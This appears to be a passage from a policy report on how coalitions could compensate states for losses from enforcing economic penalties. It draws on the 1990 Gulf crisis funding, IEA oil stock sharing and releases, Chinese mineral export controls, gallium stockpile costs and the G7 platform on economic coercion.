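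Boutros-Ghali's report also explains how to count such losses. If a country can no longer export to the target, its loss is the value of those exports minus the imported materials needed to make them. If it can buy a lost import elsewhere, only the extra cost counts. Jordan, for example, had to replace Iraqi oil with oil bought on ordinary commercial terms. A lost import that is hard to replace can cost far more than its price, as Europe's carmakers found with Nexperia's chips.

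He thought it best to estimate losses over six months to a year, since a country will eventually find other uses for the goods and money it can no longer send to the target. It was harder to separate the effects of the embargo from those of the rest of the crisis. Oil-importing countries suffered from the Gulf crisis whether or not they had traded with Iraq. Governments also disagreed about whether the cost of bringing workers home from Iraq and Kuwait, or of sheltering refugees in Jordan, was an effect of the sanctions. Any fund that repays a share of losses, including the European Union's planned solidarity mechanism, must settle such questions.

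### The Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group

Most of the money came through the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group, which the United States set up in September 1990. The Group had no connection with the United Nations. The British government told the House of Lords that the U.S. Treasury chaired and staffed it, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank advised it, and any country that gave aid could join (Hansard, 1991). The Group concentrated on Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which it called the front-line states.

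Donors pledged quickly, and at a meeting on 5 November 1990 the Group announced $10.4 billion for the three countries. Gulf donors promised $6.0 billion of this, the European Community $2.2 billion and others $2.2 billion, according to Hansard (1990). By mid-January 1991 total pledges had reached $13.4 billion, including $2.9 billion for other affected countries, and donors were supposed to pay by the end of the year.

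Payment was slower. By 10 May 1991, nine months after the embargo began, donors had paid a little over half. The best breakdown is in *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Conahan, 1991), testimony to Congress by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the American government's auditor.

| Donor | Pledged ($ billion) | Paid ($ billion) | Share paid |
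|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | 9.8 | 6.7 | 68% |
| European Community and members | 3.2 | 1.2 | 38% |
| Japan | 2.6 | 0.8 | 31% |
| Others | 0.5 | 0.2 | 34% |
| **Total** | **16.1** | **8.9** | **55%** |

Donors had pledged a total of about $11.4 billion to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which had received about $6.0 billion. American officials did not publish each country's amount because they feared that the recipients would argue over who had got more. The United Nations later put the figure for Jordan at about $1.3 billion over 1990–1992, including $726 million in 1991 to help it pay for imports and meet its other foreign obligations. In 1992 creditors also granted Jordan debt relief worth $1.2 billion.

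By October 1991 donors had paid $10.6 billion, or 65 percent, of the $16.2 billion then pledged, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991). The UN report gives lower totals for 1990–1991, with $15.7 billion committed and about $8.3 billion paid. The two may have counted different kinds of aid, but by either count at least a third of the money had not arrived more than a year after the embargo began. Some of the aid that did arrive was in cheap loans, which help a government through a bad year but make up for much less of the loss than grants of the same size.

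Two of the three main recipients of the money, Egypt and Turkey, never applied under Article 50 of the UN Charter. Most of the 21 states that did apply had to rely on separate aid from individual governments and on larger loans from international lenders. India and Bulgaria, for instance, received extra Soviet oil to replace what they had been buying from Iraq.

Dividing the Group's $16 billion by the applicants' $30 billion does not show what share of the losses it covered, because the $30 billion leaves out Egypt and Turkey, which together with Jordan received most of the Group's money. The sources give no comparable figure for the front-line states' losses, so it is unclear how well the scheme compensated even the countries it favoured.

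The United States was much more successful at collecting the separate contributions that allies pledged towards its own military costs. By November 1991 they had contributed $50.5 billion of the $54 billion pledged, or 94 percent, according to GAO. One likely reason is that Washington could put pressure on them, because Congress had barred arms sales to countries that failed to honour their commitments to the United States. Jordan had no such means of pressing Japan or the European Community.

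Even these pledges led to misunderstandings. American officials thought Japan had promised them $9 billion for 1991, but Japan said the money was for the multinational forces in general. The yen then fell, which reduced the pledge's dollar value to about $8.5 billion, and the United States eventually accepted $8.3 billion. Conahan knew of no formal written agreement. A chip governance coalition could avoid such disputes by putting the recipient, currency and payment date in writing beforehand.

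### Losses from an embargo and losses from retaliation

Both schemes mainly addressed the cost of enforcement. If g is the share of K that partners repay, the participation condition becomes

B + D ≥ (1 − g)K + p(1 − s)(1 − c)L.

British purchases from Yugoslavia raised g by a few percentage points at most, and Gulf donors presumably raised it much more. Both did little to raise c, the share of retaliation losses that partners repay.

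Article 50 covers only problems that arise from carrying out the Council's measures, and the Charter has no equivalent of the Covenant's promise about special measures aimed at one member. Mozambique, for example, cut its economic ties with Rhodesia in 1976, after independence, and Rhodesian forces attacked its territory. In 1977 the Security Council asked governments to help with the resulting economic loss and destruction of property. But Boutros-Ghali's report attributes this damage to the attacks, not the sanctions, which would put it outside Article 50.

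Economic retaliation is harder to classify. The report lists savings and other assets that the sanctioned state has frozen or confiscated, and debts it has stopped paying, among the losses that may count. An unpaid debt may result from the embargo, because Iraq had agreed to repay some of its creditors in oil and could not deliver it. But freezing a foreigner's savings is the sanctioned state's own choice and is much closer to retaliation.

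A ban on gallium exports to an enforcing state would also be the target's choice. The enforcing state could argue that it would still have its gallium if it had not carried out the penalty, and a reluctant donor could cite Mozambique in reply. In any case, Articles 49 and 50 apply only to measures of the Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto. A coalition acting on its own would need its own rule, and would do well to mention retaliation explicitly, as the Covenant did.

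Retaliation is also harder to budget for. Coalition members know which sales they are about to ban, so they can estimate K fairly well in advance. But the punished state chooses how to retaliate, and it can look for a member or product that the fund does not cover.

### Did payment change anyone's decision?

Boutros-Ghali thought that relief was fair and that it could encourage states to cooperate with the Council's decisions. The evidence from 1935 offers little support for the second claim, perhaps because the relief was so small. Yugoslavia reluctantly joined the sanctions before Britain issued its order on eggs and poultry. *Economic Sanctions*, a newspaper report of December 1935, said that Austria and Hungary opposed sanctions on Italy in principle and that Italy was one of Austria's best customers. Proposal V offered help to any participant that lost sales, but neither country changed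 its mind.

In 1990 the amounts were large enough to matter, but governments again made their main decisions before the money was arranged. Turkey shut the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil across its territory in August, before the Coordination Group existed. The 21 states that applied under Article 50 all stressed that they were fully observing the embargo. The Council's resolution was binding, so no UN member could lawfully stay out, and money was more likely to affect how strictly and for how long a government enforced the embargo than whether it joined. Jordan would be the most useful case because of its close economic ties to Iraq, but the GAO and UN figures cover what it received, not how well it policed its border.

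Egypt's case is also hard to interpret because its debt relief was probably more a reward for joining the military coalition than compensation for lost trade. Egypt sent some 30,000 troops and 400 tanks to Saudi Arabia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Keeping an Eye on the Allies*, and the United States forgave about $7 billion of Egyptian debt. Private promises may have preceded the public pledges, so the timing does not prove that money was irrelevant in August.

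The evidence is clearer that the money depended more on the Coordination Group than on Article 50 appeals. When the Council imposed sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro in 1992, affected neighbours could use the same Article 50 procedure, and a committee issued much the same appeals, but no similar group backed them. By November 1993, two to four months after Boutros-Ghali sent his letters, only 11 governments had replied. Four of these, including Malawi and Nigeria, said they could not afford to help, and Hungary and Turkey described their own losses. More help may have followed, but the Coordination Group had announced $10.4 billion within three months of the embargo on Iraq.

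The United States organised the funding during the Gulf crisis. It had influence over rich donors and a strong interest in keeping the coalition together, but it gave little economic aid itself. A confidential British table from the time, *Burden-Sharing*, lists only $66 million in American economic aid, not counting the Egyptian debt. Kuwait's military and economic contributions came to about 22 percent of its annual output, and Saudi Arabia's to almost 9 percent. Both had a clear reason to pay, because Iraq had occupied Kuwait and was threatening Saudi Arabia. Chip tampering would probably have no victim with as much at stake and as much money to spend. The United States might again organise a fund, but it would have to find donors among governments that each gained only a modest amount of security from the penalty.

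## Shared stockpiles of oil and critical minerals

Under the compensation schemes of 1935 and 1990, governments had to find help for states that were already suffering losses. With a stockpile, governments pay in advance and can act within weeks. The largest shared system covers oil and belongs to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrial countries founded in 1974 after an oil crisis. Most of its 32 members must hold oil reserves, and they have released them together six times. No comparable treaty covers gallium, germanium or the rare earths, whose export China has repeatedly restricted in its disputes over chips and tariffs.

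### The 90-day rule

Each IEA member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, based on the previous year's daily average. For example, a country that uses 1 million barrels a day and produces 400,000 must hold 54 million barrels. Net exporters such as Canada and Norway have no such obligation. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, reproduced on Likumi.lv, initially required 60 days, and members raised the level in steps to 90 in January 1980, according to the IEA's history.

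Governments can choose who holds their emergency oil. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* explains that the United States owns its emergency stocks, Germany uses a separate agency, and the United Kingdom obliges companies to keep a minimum. Oil that companies hold for ordinary business also counts toward the stockholding requirement, which makes it cheaper to meet. A country may keep its stock abroad if the host government guarantees access in a crisis. A small member of a chip governance coalition could store gallium in a partner country under the same arrangement.

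When a serious disruption threatens, the IEA's staff estimate how much supply the market will lose and how much commercial stock and spare production could replace it. They may then recommend a joint release. Consultation should take a couple of days, and each member is meant to contribute in proportion to its oil consumption. Governments sell their own oil or let companies run down the stocks they normally have to keep.

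Oil released from a shared stockpile goes to the market rather than to the country that has lost most. Extra supply anywhere tends to lower the world price, which helps everyone who buys oil, including countries that contributed nothing.

### The promise to share with one member

In 1973, Arab producers embargoed oil to the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel. The 1974 treaty has rules for a member that loses its oil while others still have theirs. They apply when the member's consumption would fall by more than 7 percent.

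Suppose an embargo would take 200,000 barrels a day from a country that normally uses 1 million. The country must absorb the first 70,000 barrels, or 7 percent of its normal use, itself. The other members supply the remaining 130,000, divided according to how much oil each uses, either from reserves or by cutting their own consumption. The embargoed country pays the normal commercial price. In the participation condition, this rule raises s, the share of the loss that stocks and other suppliers avert, but not c, because nobody compensates the country.

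Once the IEA's staff find that a country has passed the 7 percent threshold, a committee and then the Governing Board review the finding, with 48 hours for each step. The whole review takes at most eight days, and members then have 15 days to act. Sharing goes ahead unless a special majority of the board votes to stop it, so a government facing an embargo does not have to win a vote to get help. If the staff make no finding, the country can take its case to the board, but it then needs a majority in its favour.

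By the mid-1990s, when the IEA wrote its history, members had never activated this system, although individual countries had suffered shortfalls of 7 percent. Sweden formally asked for help in 1979, but members found another solution. Since then the IEA's collective actions have relied on releasing oil to the market.

The Oil & Gas Journal editorial *Iea's Weakening System* argued that no single country is likely to lose 7 percent of its supply, because a buyer that loses one supplier bids for oil from others, which spreads the shortage through the world as a higher price. The journal's earlier editorial *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if asked to share. This was a guess that members have never tested.

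The first objection applies less to minerals. China controls its mineral exports by licence and can refuse one country while supplying its neighbours. If the neighbours fear losing their own licences, they might not resell to it. The refused country could then run short while others had plenty, which is the situation the 1974 rules were written for.

### The releases of 2022 and 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, IEA members agreed on two releases totalling 183 million barrels, according to Bloomberg Government's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026). In July 2022, the U.S. Treasury estimated that American and allied releases had lowered the American petrol price by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. The range is wide because it is hard to estimate what the price would otherwise have been. The 2022 releases were far larger than the one in 2011, when twelve members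 supplied about 60 million barrels to replace Libyan oil (Clayton, 2012).

A much harder test came in 2026, when war broke out in the Middle East on 28 February and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped. Oil flows through the strait fell from around 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million between March and May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). On 11 March all 32 IEA members agreed to make 400 million barrels available, enough to replace the lost flow for about 23 days.

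The individual pledges added up to slightly more, at 426 million barrels, according to a country table that the IEA (2026) published later that month. The United States promised 172 million, or 40 percent, Japan 80 million, and Estonia 0.3 million. About two-thirds of the total was to come from public stocks and most of the rest from companies, while Canada and Mexico, which have no stockholding obligation, offered extra production. Asian and Pacific members could start releasing oil at once, but European and American oil would become available only from the end of March, according to an IEA (2026) update.

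In May the joint release was adding 2.5 million barrels a day, about 14 percent of the oil traffic lost through the Strait of Hormuz. Supply had fallen by less than the traffic because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more oil through pipelines that avoid the strait. China, which is not a member, eased the shortage more than the joint release did. It had stored large amounts of oil before the war and cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May, partly by using less oil.

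The release did not prevent a price shock. North Sea crude reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, almost a month after the announcement and more than double its pre-war level. The price later eased as demand fell and hopes of a peace agreement grew. The IEA credits emergency stocks, along with new shipping routes and flexible refineries, with averting a more severe crisis, but does not estimate how much the stocks alone affected prices.

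The stocks then had to last much longer than planned. An American–Iranian agreement in June was supposed to reopen the strait, but the strait was still closed in August, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). Members had released 164 million barrels by mid-May (Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*) and 325 million by early October. Between those dates they released an average of little more than 1 million barrels a day. Diesel was in short supply by then. On 15 October the board agreed to speed up the remaining deliveries, which would take the total above 400 million barrels (Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026).

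Members had thus delivered about four-fifths of their promise in seven months, while the donors of the Gulf crisis had paid 65 percent of theirs after more than a year. Oil pledges are easier to keep because the oil already exists and governments sell it instead of giving it away. Members still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks in October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). Refilling the stocks may be harder. Occhino (2026) reported in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that a federal watchdog had warned that the American reserve is ageing and shrinking and has no target size.

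Reserves might also discourage a supplier from cutting off oil, which is deterrence by denial. The IEA's history raises this possibility but says nobody can verify it. The events of 2026 cannot settle the question either, because the strait closed as a result of war, not a supplier's calculation of how long the reserves would last.

### China's mineral controls since 2023

China imposed licensing on exports of gallium and germanium in July 2023. It added antimony in September 2024, and on 3 December 2024 it banned sales of all three to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite, according to ORF America's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls*. The ban changed little in practice for gallium and germanium. Chinese customs data cited by Fortune (2024) showed no exports of either to the United States earlier that year, so licensing alone had already stopped direct trade.

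These first Chinese controls on mineral exports were mainly a response to American restrictions on semiconductors and advanced computing, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025). A penalty for chip tampering could include similar restrictions on semiconductors and advanced computing.

China's 2025 export controls were tied more to the tariff dispute. China began requiring export licences for tungsten and four other minerals in February and for seven rare earths on 4 April. Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, writes that China then cut rare-earth supplies to almost every country, although its dispute was with the United States. European companies were among those that lost supplies.

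On 9 October 2025 China announced that it would require export licences for five more rare earths, which Dawn's *What critical minerals are on China's export control list now?* lists as holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. The new rules also applied outside China, so a European company shipping a component to Ukraine, for instance, would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained even traces of Chinese rare earths.

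After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan that month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the ban on sales to the United States until 27 November. It kept the April controls and the older licensing. The White House claimed that China had promised to issue general licences that would in effect remove every control imposed since 2023, but Beijing never announced this. Exports partly recovered in late 2025 and early 2026 but, according to Teer, stayed well below normal.

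China has since extended both suspensions by about two months. The October rules are now due to return on 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)), the same day the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended until 27 January, but China still forbids selling the American military dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

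Meanwhile China targeted Japan, which had imposed no penalty. On 6 January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about a possible emergency over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods that could strengthen Japan's military. CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* notes that China's broad definition of such goods includes rare earths, gallium, germanium and magnets. In February China put 20 Japanese organisations, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list, saying it could not verify how they used its exports. Trade data later showed that shipments to Japan of several minerals, mainly those related to defence, had stalled, according to ANKASAM's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

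### Who holds mineral stocks

Japan's government has stored rare metals for domestic industry since 1983, and a state-owned agency, JOGMEC, now manages the stock. The usual target is 60 days of national use, but a strategy adopted in 2020 allows up to 180 days for metals whose supply is politically risky. The government keeps the amounts of individual metals secret, so a supplier can't calculate exactly when Japan would run out. The secrecy also makes it harder for allies to know what they could ask for.

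South Korea's government decided in 2023 to raise its public stocks of critical minerals from 54 days of use to 100. As in Japan, the stocks are meant for the country's own manufacturers.

The United States is spending far more. In February 2026, President Trump announced Project Vault, funded by a loan of up to $10 billion from the government's Export-Import Bank and about $1.7 billion of private money. Manufacturers pay to have materials bought and stored for them, so they have first access to those materials. An ally that lost its gallium supply after punishing chip tampering would have to persuade both the US government and those companies to release some.

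In the European Union, a 2024 law on critical raw materials lets the European Commission compare national stocks and suggest safe levels, but governments do not have to follow its advice. The law also lets companies pool their purchases. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a European centre to organise joint buying and storage, starting with a pilot project. It has since worked on reducing dependence more directly, and in June 2026 the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that companies might have to use at least three suppliers (Euronews' *Trade commissioner pledges 'new tool' to diversify suppliers* (2026)). By October, businesses were worried about the rule's cost and which industries it would cover (Euronews' *EU's push to reduce reliance on China could come at a price* (2026)).

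The IEA also runs a voluntary critical minerals security programme, through which it advises governments on stockpiling. But the sharing rules in its treaty apply only to oil and oil products, and none of the national mineral schemes gives an allied government a comparable right to supplies.

### What 90 days of gallium would cost

Stockpiling a metal that is used in small quantities costs little. In recent years, American companies have reported using about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, not counting the gallium in imported wafers. For a country with that level of use, a 90-day stock would be about 5 tonnes and would cost about $5 million at an assumed price of $1,000 a kilogram.

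| Cover | Gallium needed (tonnes) | Cost at $1,000/kg | Cost at $2,000/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.9 | $4.9 million | $9.9 million |
| 180 days | 9.9 | $9.9 million | $19.7 million |
| 3 years | 60 | $60 million | $120 million |

Storage, insurance and interest would add to this every year. At 5 percent, a year's interest on the 90-day stock would be about $250,000 at the lower price. Even the three-year stock would cost little compared with a national budget.

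New production takes about three years even under good conditions. Metlen, a Greek metals company, announced in January 2025 that it would recover gallium at its existing alumina plant and aimed to reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028. A refinery on a new site would probably take longer. If an embargo began on the day someone decided to build, a 90-day stock would cover only about 8 percent of a three-year wait.

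Recycling and other suppliers can make a stockpile last much longer. Japan, for example, recovers some gallium from scrap, as Fortune noted. If these sources cover a share r of normal use, a stock equal to S days of normal use lasts S/(1 − r) days. With r at 40 percent, a 90-day stock would last 150 days.

The same figures give a rough value for s in the participation condition. If losses are proportional to the missing metal and the embargo lasts T days, then

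s = r + S/T,

up to a maximum of 1. For a three-year embargo with r at 40 percent, a 90-day stock brings s to about 0.48, and almost all of that comes from the other suppliers. For an embargo of 120 days, the same stock and suppliers would cover the whole need. Governments could also improve on these figures by sending the metal first to the factories whose closure would do most damage.

The length of the embargo therefore matters, and China's record suggests that total stoppages may be short. Its rare-earth exports almost stopped in April 2025 but rose again for most materials later that year. If supply then stayed 20 percent below normal, a 90-day stock could fill the gap for 450 days. But during a long, partial shortage, a government cannot know whether to use its stock or save it for a complete ban.

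### What a warehouse of metal cannot replace

The gallium calculation holds only if factories can use what the government has stored, and many buy more finished products. Teer points out that China's controls cover magnets and semiconductor wafers as well as raw materials. A carmaker whose magnet supplier has stopped deliveries cannot use dysprosium oxide until somebody turns it into metal and then into a magnet of the right grade and shape.

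Japan is better placed than most countries to do this. The Japanese magnet maker Shin-Etsu can produce about 3,400 tonnes a year in Japan and Vietnam, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions*. Another, Proterial, has begun to make magnets without dysprosium or terbium, scarce rare earths that help magnets withstand heat. Benchmark still expects little substitution in the short term. A country without such companies would have to store finished magnets, and it could easily choose types that its factories no longer needed by the time an embargo came.

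Chips are even harder to stockpile, since one car can contain many kinds and each must be certified for its use. Choosing what to hold is a problem even with oil, which is fairly uniform. The IEA lets members hold either crude or refined fuel, and in October 2026 they had to give priority to diesel because the market lacked it.

Stockpiling also raises prices. A country that built a 90-day stockpile within a year would increase its purchases by a quarter, and one that built a three-year stockpile over three years would double them. If several allies did this at once in a small market, they would bid against one another and against their own manufacturers. Joint purchasing would reduce the bidding among allies. Slower buying would reduce both kinds of competition but leave the allies without protection for longer.

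China can also refuse to sell. Its licensing officials examine who will use a controlled material and for what, so they may notice that a shipment is going into storage. American buyers can purchase gallium directly until the suspension ends on 27 January 2027, but they still need licences. To keep foreign stocks low, Chinese officials could approve only enough for current production. Scrap and non-Chinese producers would then have to supply the reserve, which would take metal from factories already short of it.

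Governments with large stockpiles may not share them with an ally. They could keep their stocks for themselves if they feared being coerced next, and the secrecy of some national reserves would make this easy to hide. Under China's October 2025 rules, a partner could also need Beijing's permission to pass on goods containing Chinese rare earths, and might lose its own supply if it shared them without permission. A coalition could reduce this risk by filling a common reserve with metal from outside China.

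The members would also have to settle in advance who could draw on that reserve. The oil treaty's threshold of a 7 percent loss could serve as a model, with help going ahead unless a large majority objected. But a loss of that size is easier to establish for oil, because members report on it regularly, than for a metal that a few companies buy in small amounts. Those companies may regard their use of the metal as a trade secret. The members would have to start collecting figures on such metals well before anyone imposed a penalty.

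## The G7 Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion

A common mineral reserve would work only if its members shared supply figures and agreed on when one of them needed help. The G7 had already promised something similar for all kinds of economic coercion. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. G7 leaders launched the Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion at a summit in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023. No public document appears to describe a case that the Platform has handled, so outsiders have to judge it by its founding text, later G7 statements and what members did when China restricted its exports.

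### What the leaders agreed in Hiroshima

G7 trade ministers first took up economic coercion in September 2022, under the German presidency, according to *Cooperation Among Like-Minded Countries on Economic Coercion*, a review by Japan's trade ministry (METI). Japan, which held the presidency in 2023, was keen to formalise cooperation, according to Chatham House's *Five priorities for G7 to strengthen economic security* (2023). Chatham House thought it more realistic for members to agree on what counts as coercion than to create a shared legal instrument against it.

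In the platform's founding text, G7 leaders (2023) undertook to warn each other early, share information quickly, consult regularly and assess situations together. They also undertook to "explore coordinated responses" and counter coercion "where appropriate", but they created no instrument for collective defence. They would coordinate support "as appropriate" for states, economies and "entities" under pressure, which could include companies. The promise extended to partners outside the G7, including small economies.

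The Platform does not oblige any member to act. Unlike the 1974 oil treaty, the Hiroshima statement sets no threshold that triggers help, so a government under pressure has to persuade the others that its case deserves a response. The leaders did not set up a secretariat. National officials do the work, and the attention it gets is likely to depend on which country holds the yearly presidency. The Platform also has no fund, so it cannot by itself raise c, the share of losses that partners repay.

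The leaders also left out any list of counter-measures. Publishing one can be unwise, since the coercing government can prepare for the measures on it, but without a list that government has no specific loss to fear. Members may respond only "in accordance with our respective legal systems", so a government without legal power to raise tariffs against coercion would need a new law before joining a tariff response.

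DispatchLIVE's *G7 leaders agree to new initiative to fight economic coercion* (2023) reported that the statement did not name China, although the British government had pointed to Chinese conduct when it outlined the plan a day earlier. The leaders promised that attempts to exploit economic dependence would "fail and face consequences". In ITIF's *G-7 Leaders Take Strong Stance on China* (2023), Stephen Ezell, a vice president of the Washington think tank, took the Platform as evidence that G7 countries would come to one another's defence. The leaders did not say what the consequences would be or who would impose them.

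### The Platform's public record

In June 2023 Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States joined Australia and New Zealand in a separate declaration against trade-related coercion. France, Germany and Italy did not join.

The Platform next came up in October, when the G7's trade ministers met in Osaka and welcomed "the ongoing work by our trade officials" that contributed to it. They also wanted companies to know that their trade and investment could unintentionally help a coercing country. This came close to a warning against backfilling, though the ministers asked companies only to consider the information when making decisions. Australia, Chile, India, Indonesia and Kenya attended as guests, according to Air Freight News' *G-7 trade heads seek wider support against economic coercion*.

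Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 with other priorities. CSIS's *Previewing the Italian G7 Presidency* found economic security "more muted" on its agenda, and EPC's *The Apulia G7 Summit* reports that Washington and Rome disagreed beforehand about how prominent the subject should be. At the Apulia summit that June, the leaders nevertheless directed the Platform to "actively monitor areas of concern and key threats". In their communiqué, they also said they would use it to address "potential, emerging, and ongoing cases" of coercion.

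A month later the G7 trade ministers (2024) reported that this monitoring was under way. Their working lunch on economic security lasted about 40 minutes, and they agreed to exchange more information on export controls for critical minerals (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *G7 Trade Ministers' Meeting*, 2024). Nine other countries, including South Korea and Vietnam, joined the opening session on supply chains, but the ministers did not say that any of them took part in the Platform.

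That July 2024 statement appears to be the last official G7 text to mention the Platform by name. There is no published list of its meetings, budget or outside participants, and no public sign that it has rehearsed a response to economic coercion. Officials from eight countries and the EU practised such a response in Reykjavik in May 2025, according to Hybrid CoE's *Economic coercion in focus at conference and table-top exercise in Iceland*. The organisers were Hybrid CoE (a European centre that studies hybrid threats), the U.S. State Department, Icelandic institutions and others, not the G7.

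### Three Chinese measures and the G7's response

In July 2023, about six weeks after the Hiroshima summit, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. About three months later, the G7 trade ministers met in Osaka and expressed "concern" over recent controls on mineral exports without naming China, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. They were firmer about food, calling for the "immediate repeal" of import curbs on Japanese products, which China had imposed after Japan released waste water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. The ministers' statement refers to the Platform, but the passage METI reproduces about it does not mention gallium or germanium.

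At Apulia in June 2024, G7 leaders called on China by name to refrain from export controls on critical minerals that could disrupt supply (Medicine Hat News, 2024). China tightened its controls twice more that year. It might have done more without the appeal, but nothing in the public record suggests so.

The G7 responded to China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 with an investment plan, the Critical Minerals Action Plan, which Canada launched about ten weeks later at the summit in Kananaskis. Members would coordinate investment in mining, processing, manufacturing and recycling, and would work with Australia, India and South Korea on how mineral markets could reflect the real costs of responsible production. Crebo-Rediker, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), describes the plan in *Designing Resilience* as separate from the Platform. She warns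 that the plan's timelines and costs do not match the immediacy of the threat. A new refinery would have opened years too late to help a factory that ran out of magnets in 2025.

China announced much wider controls that October, but a truce between Washington and Beijing suspended them within weeks. As with Nexperia's chips, relief came from a bargain between two governments. The G7's foreign ministers met in November, after the truce, and expressed concern about "non-market policies that could disrupt critical minerals supply chains", according to VOV World's *G7 foreign ministers' joint statement addresses global hotspots*. A G7 statement of 8 December, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), expressed "deep concern" over export controls on minerals.

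The pressure on Japan built up more slowly, which should have given an early-warning system time to work. By mid-November 2025 China had postponed ministerial meetings, restricted food imports and hinted at broader sanctions, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026). It demanded that Prime Minister Takaichi retract her remarks on Taiwan. G7 officials had about seven weeks to prepare before 6 January 2026, when China banned exports of dual-use goods that could strengthen Japan's military. No government has said that they used the Platform to do so.

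The potential damage was large. BOFIT cites a Nomura Research Institute estimate that over 40 percent of Japan's goods imports from China in 2024 fell under the dual-use definition. That share is an upper limit on what the ban could stop, because most of those goods go to civilian buyers.

Jiji Press' *G-7 Ministers Discuss Cooperation on Rare Earth Supplies* (2026) reported that G7 finance ministers met in Washington with officials from Australia and other resource-producing countries six days after the ban. The meeting was by far the fastest of the three responses, though it is unclear whether the ban prompted it. According to Jiji Press' *G-7 Agrees to Swiftly Address Rare Earth Supply Issue* (2026), the ministers discussed setting floor prices for rare earths. A guaranteed minimum price would protect mines outside China when cheap Chinese supplies flood the market. It could encourage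 new production over several years, but it would not replace the shipments Japanese factories were waiting for that winter.

The trade ministers held their first meeting under the French presidency on 23 February. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The 1st G7 Trade Ministers' Meeting (Online)* (2026) records that they discussed mineral supplies and the World Trade Organization. It does not mention coercion or the Platform, even though Japan was the country under pressure. The French Foreign Ministry's *First Trade Ministers' Meeting Under the French G7 Presidency* lists four trade priorities. Coercion is not among them, although one of them, more resilient supply chains, overlaps with it.

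The trade ministers of the G7 (2026) met again in Paris in May and expressed "grave concerns" about coercion through "arbitrary export restrictions". Free Malaysia Today's *G7 decries 'economic coercion' in swipe at China* (2026) described this as a clear rebuke to Beijing, but the ministers named neither China nor Japan.

### What the leaders promised at Évian

The G7 leaders came closer to describing Japan's situation at their summit in Évian. In their 17 June declaration on critical minerals, they objected to "retaliatory measures on critical minerals and their related dual-use items" (G7, 2026), but still named neither country. The word "retaliatory" would be useful to a chip governance coalition because it covers a mineral ban imposed in response to a penalty.

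The promises themselves have changed since 2023:

| Text | Response to coercion | Help for the target | Platform named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, May 2023 | It will "fail and face consequences" | Coordinated support, "as appropriate" | Yes |
| Leaders, June 2024 | It will fail; members are ready to act "where necessary" | Support, "as appropriate" | Yes |
| Trade ministers, July 2024 | As in June 2024 | Support, "as appropriate" | Yes |
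| Trade ministers, May 2026 | As in 2024, and members "seek to deter" it | No promise | No |
| Leaders' minerals declaration, June 2026 | As in May 2026, acting together "where necessary" | No promise | No |

For an enforcing state, the most important omission from the G7's newer texts is the promise of support. This does not prove that members have abandoned the promise, since nobody has revoked the Hiroshima statement and those texts concentrate on supply chains. But the newer texts give a finance minister deciding whether to risk retaliation less to rely on than the G7's first ones did.

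The Évian declaration contains more on minerals. Members aim to depend on a single outside supplier for less than 60 percent of their rare earths and permanent magnets by 2030, and to reach 50 percent as soon as possible. They counted 195 mineral projects announced since the start of 2026, with €64 billion of investment. They also agreed to expand their own stockpiling capacity and exchange information on how they buy and release stocks.

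A country that barely met the 60 percent target could still lose most of its supply in an embargo. The remaining 40 percent would make its stocks last longer, as in the gallium example, but only if the other suppliers kept delivering instead of selling to higher bidders.

Japan sought price floors at Évian (Asia Times, *Japan seeks G7 price floors to break China's rare earth grip*, 2026), but the leaders agreed only to keep exploring them, along with subsidies and quotas. Asia Times also reported that lithium and nickel would be the first metals stockpiled, but in the declaration the leaders chose them for a trial to trace where minerals come from.

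To carry out these plans, the leaders created a non-binding Critical Minerals Resilience and Production Alliance, which extends a 2025 Canadian initiative. According to its annex (G7, 2026), senior officials will meet at least every three months and review progress every year. A small support body, also called a platform, will have no authority to make decisions. The leaders want it to share information on stockpiles and run emergency exercises, using data from the IEA and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries on economic policy.

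The Alliance therefore has a published meeting schedule and a staffing plan, which the 2023 Platform lacks. It could take over much of the early warning that the leaders promised in Hiroshima, but only for minerals. It would offer little help to an exporter that had lost its Chinese customers or a company whose local subsidiary was under investigation.

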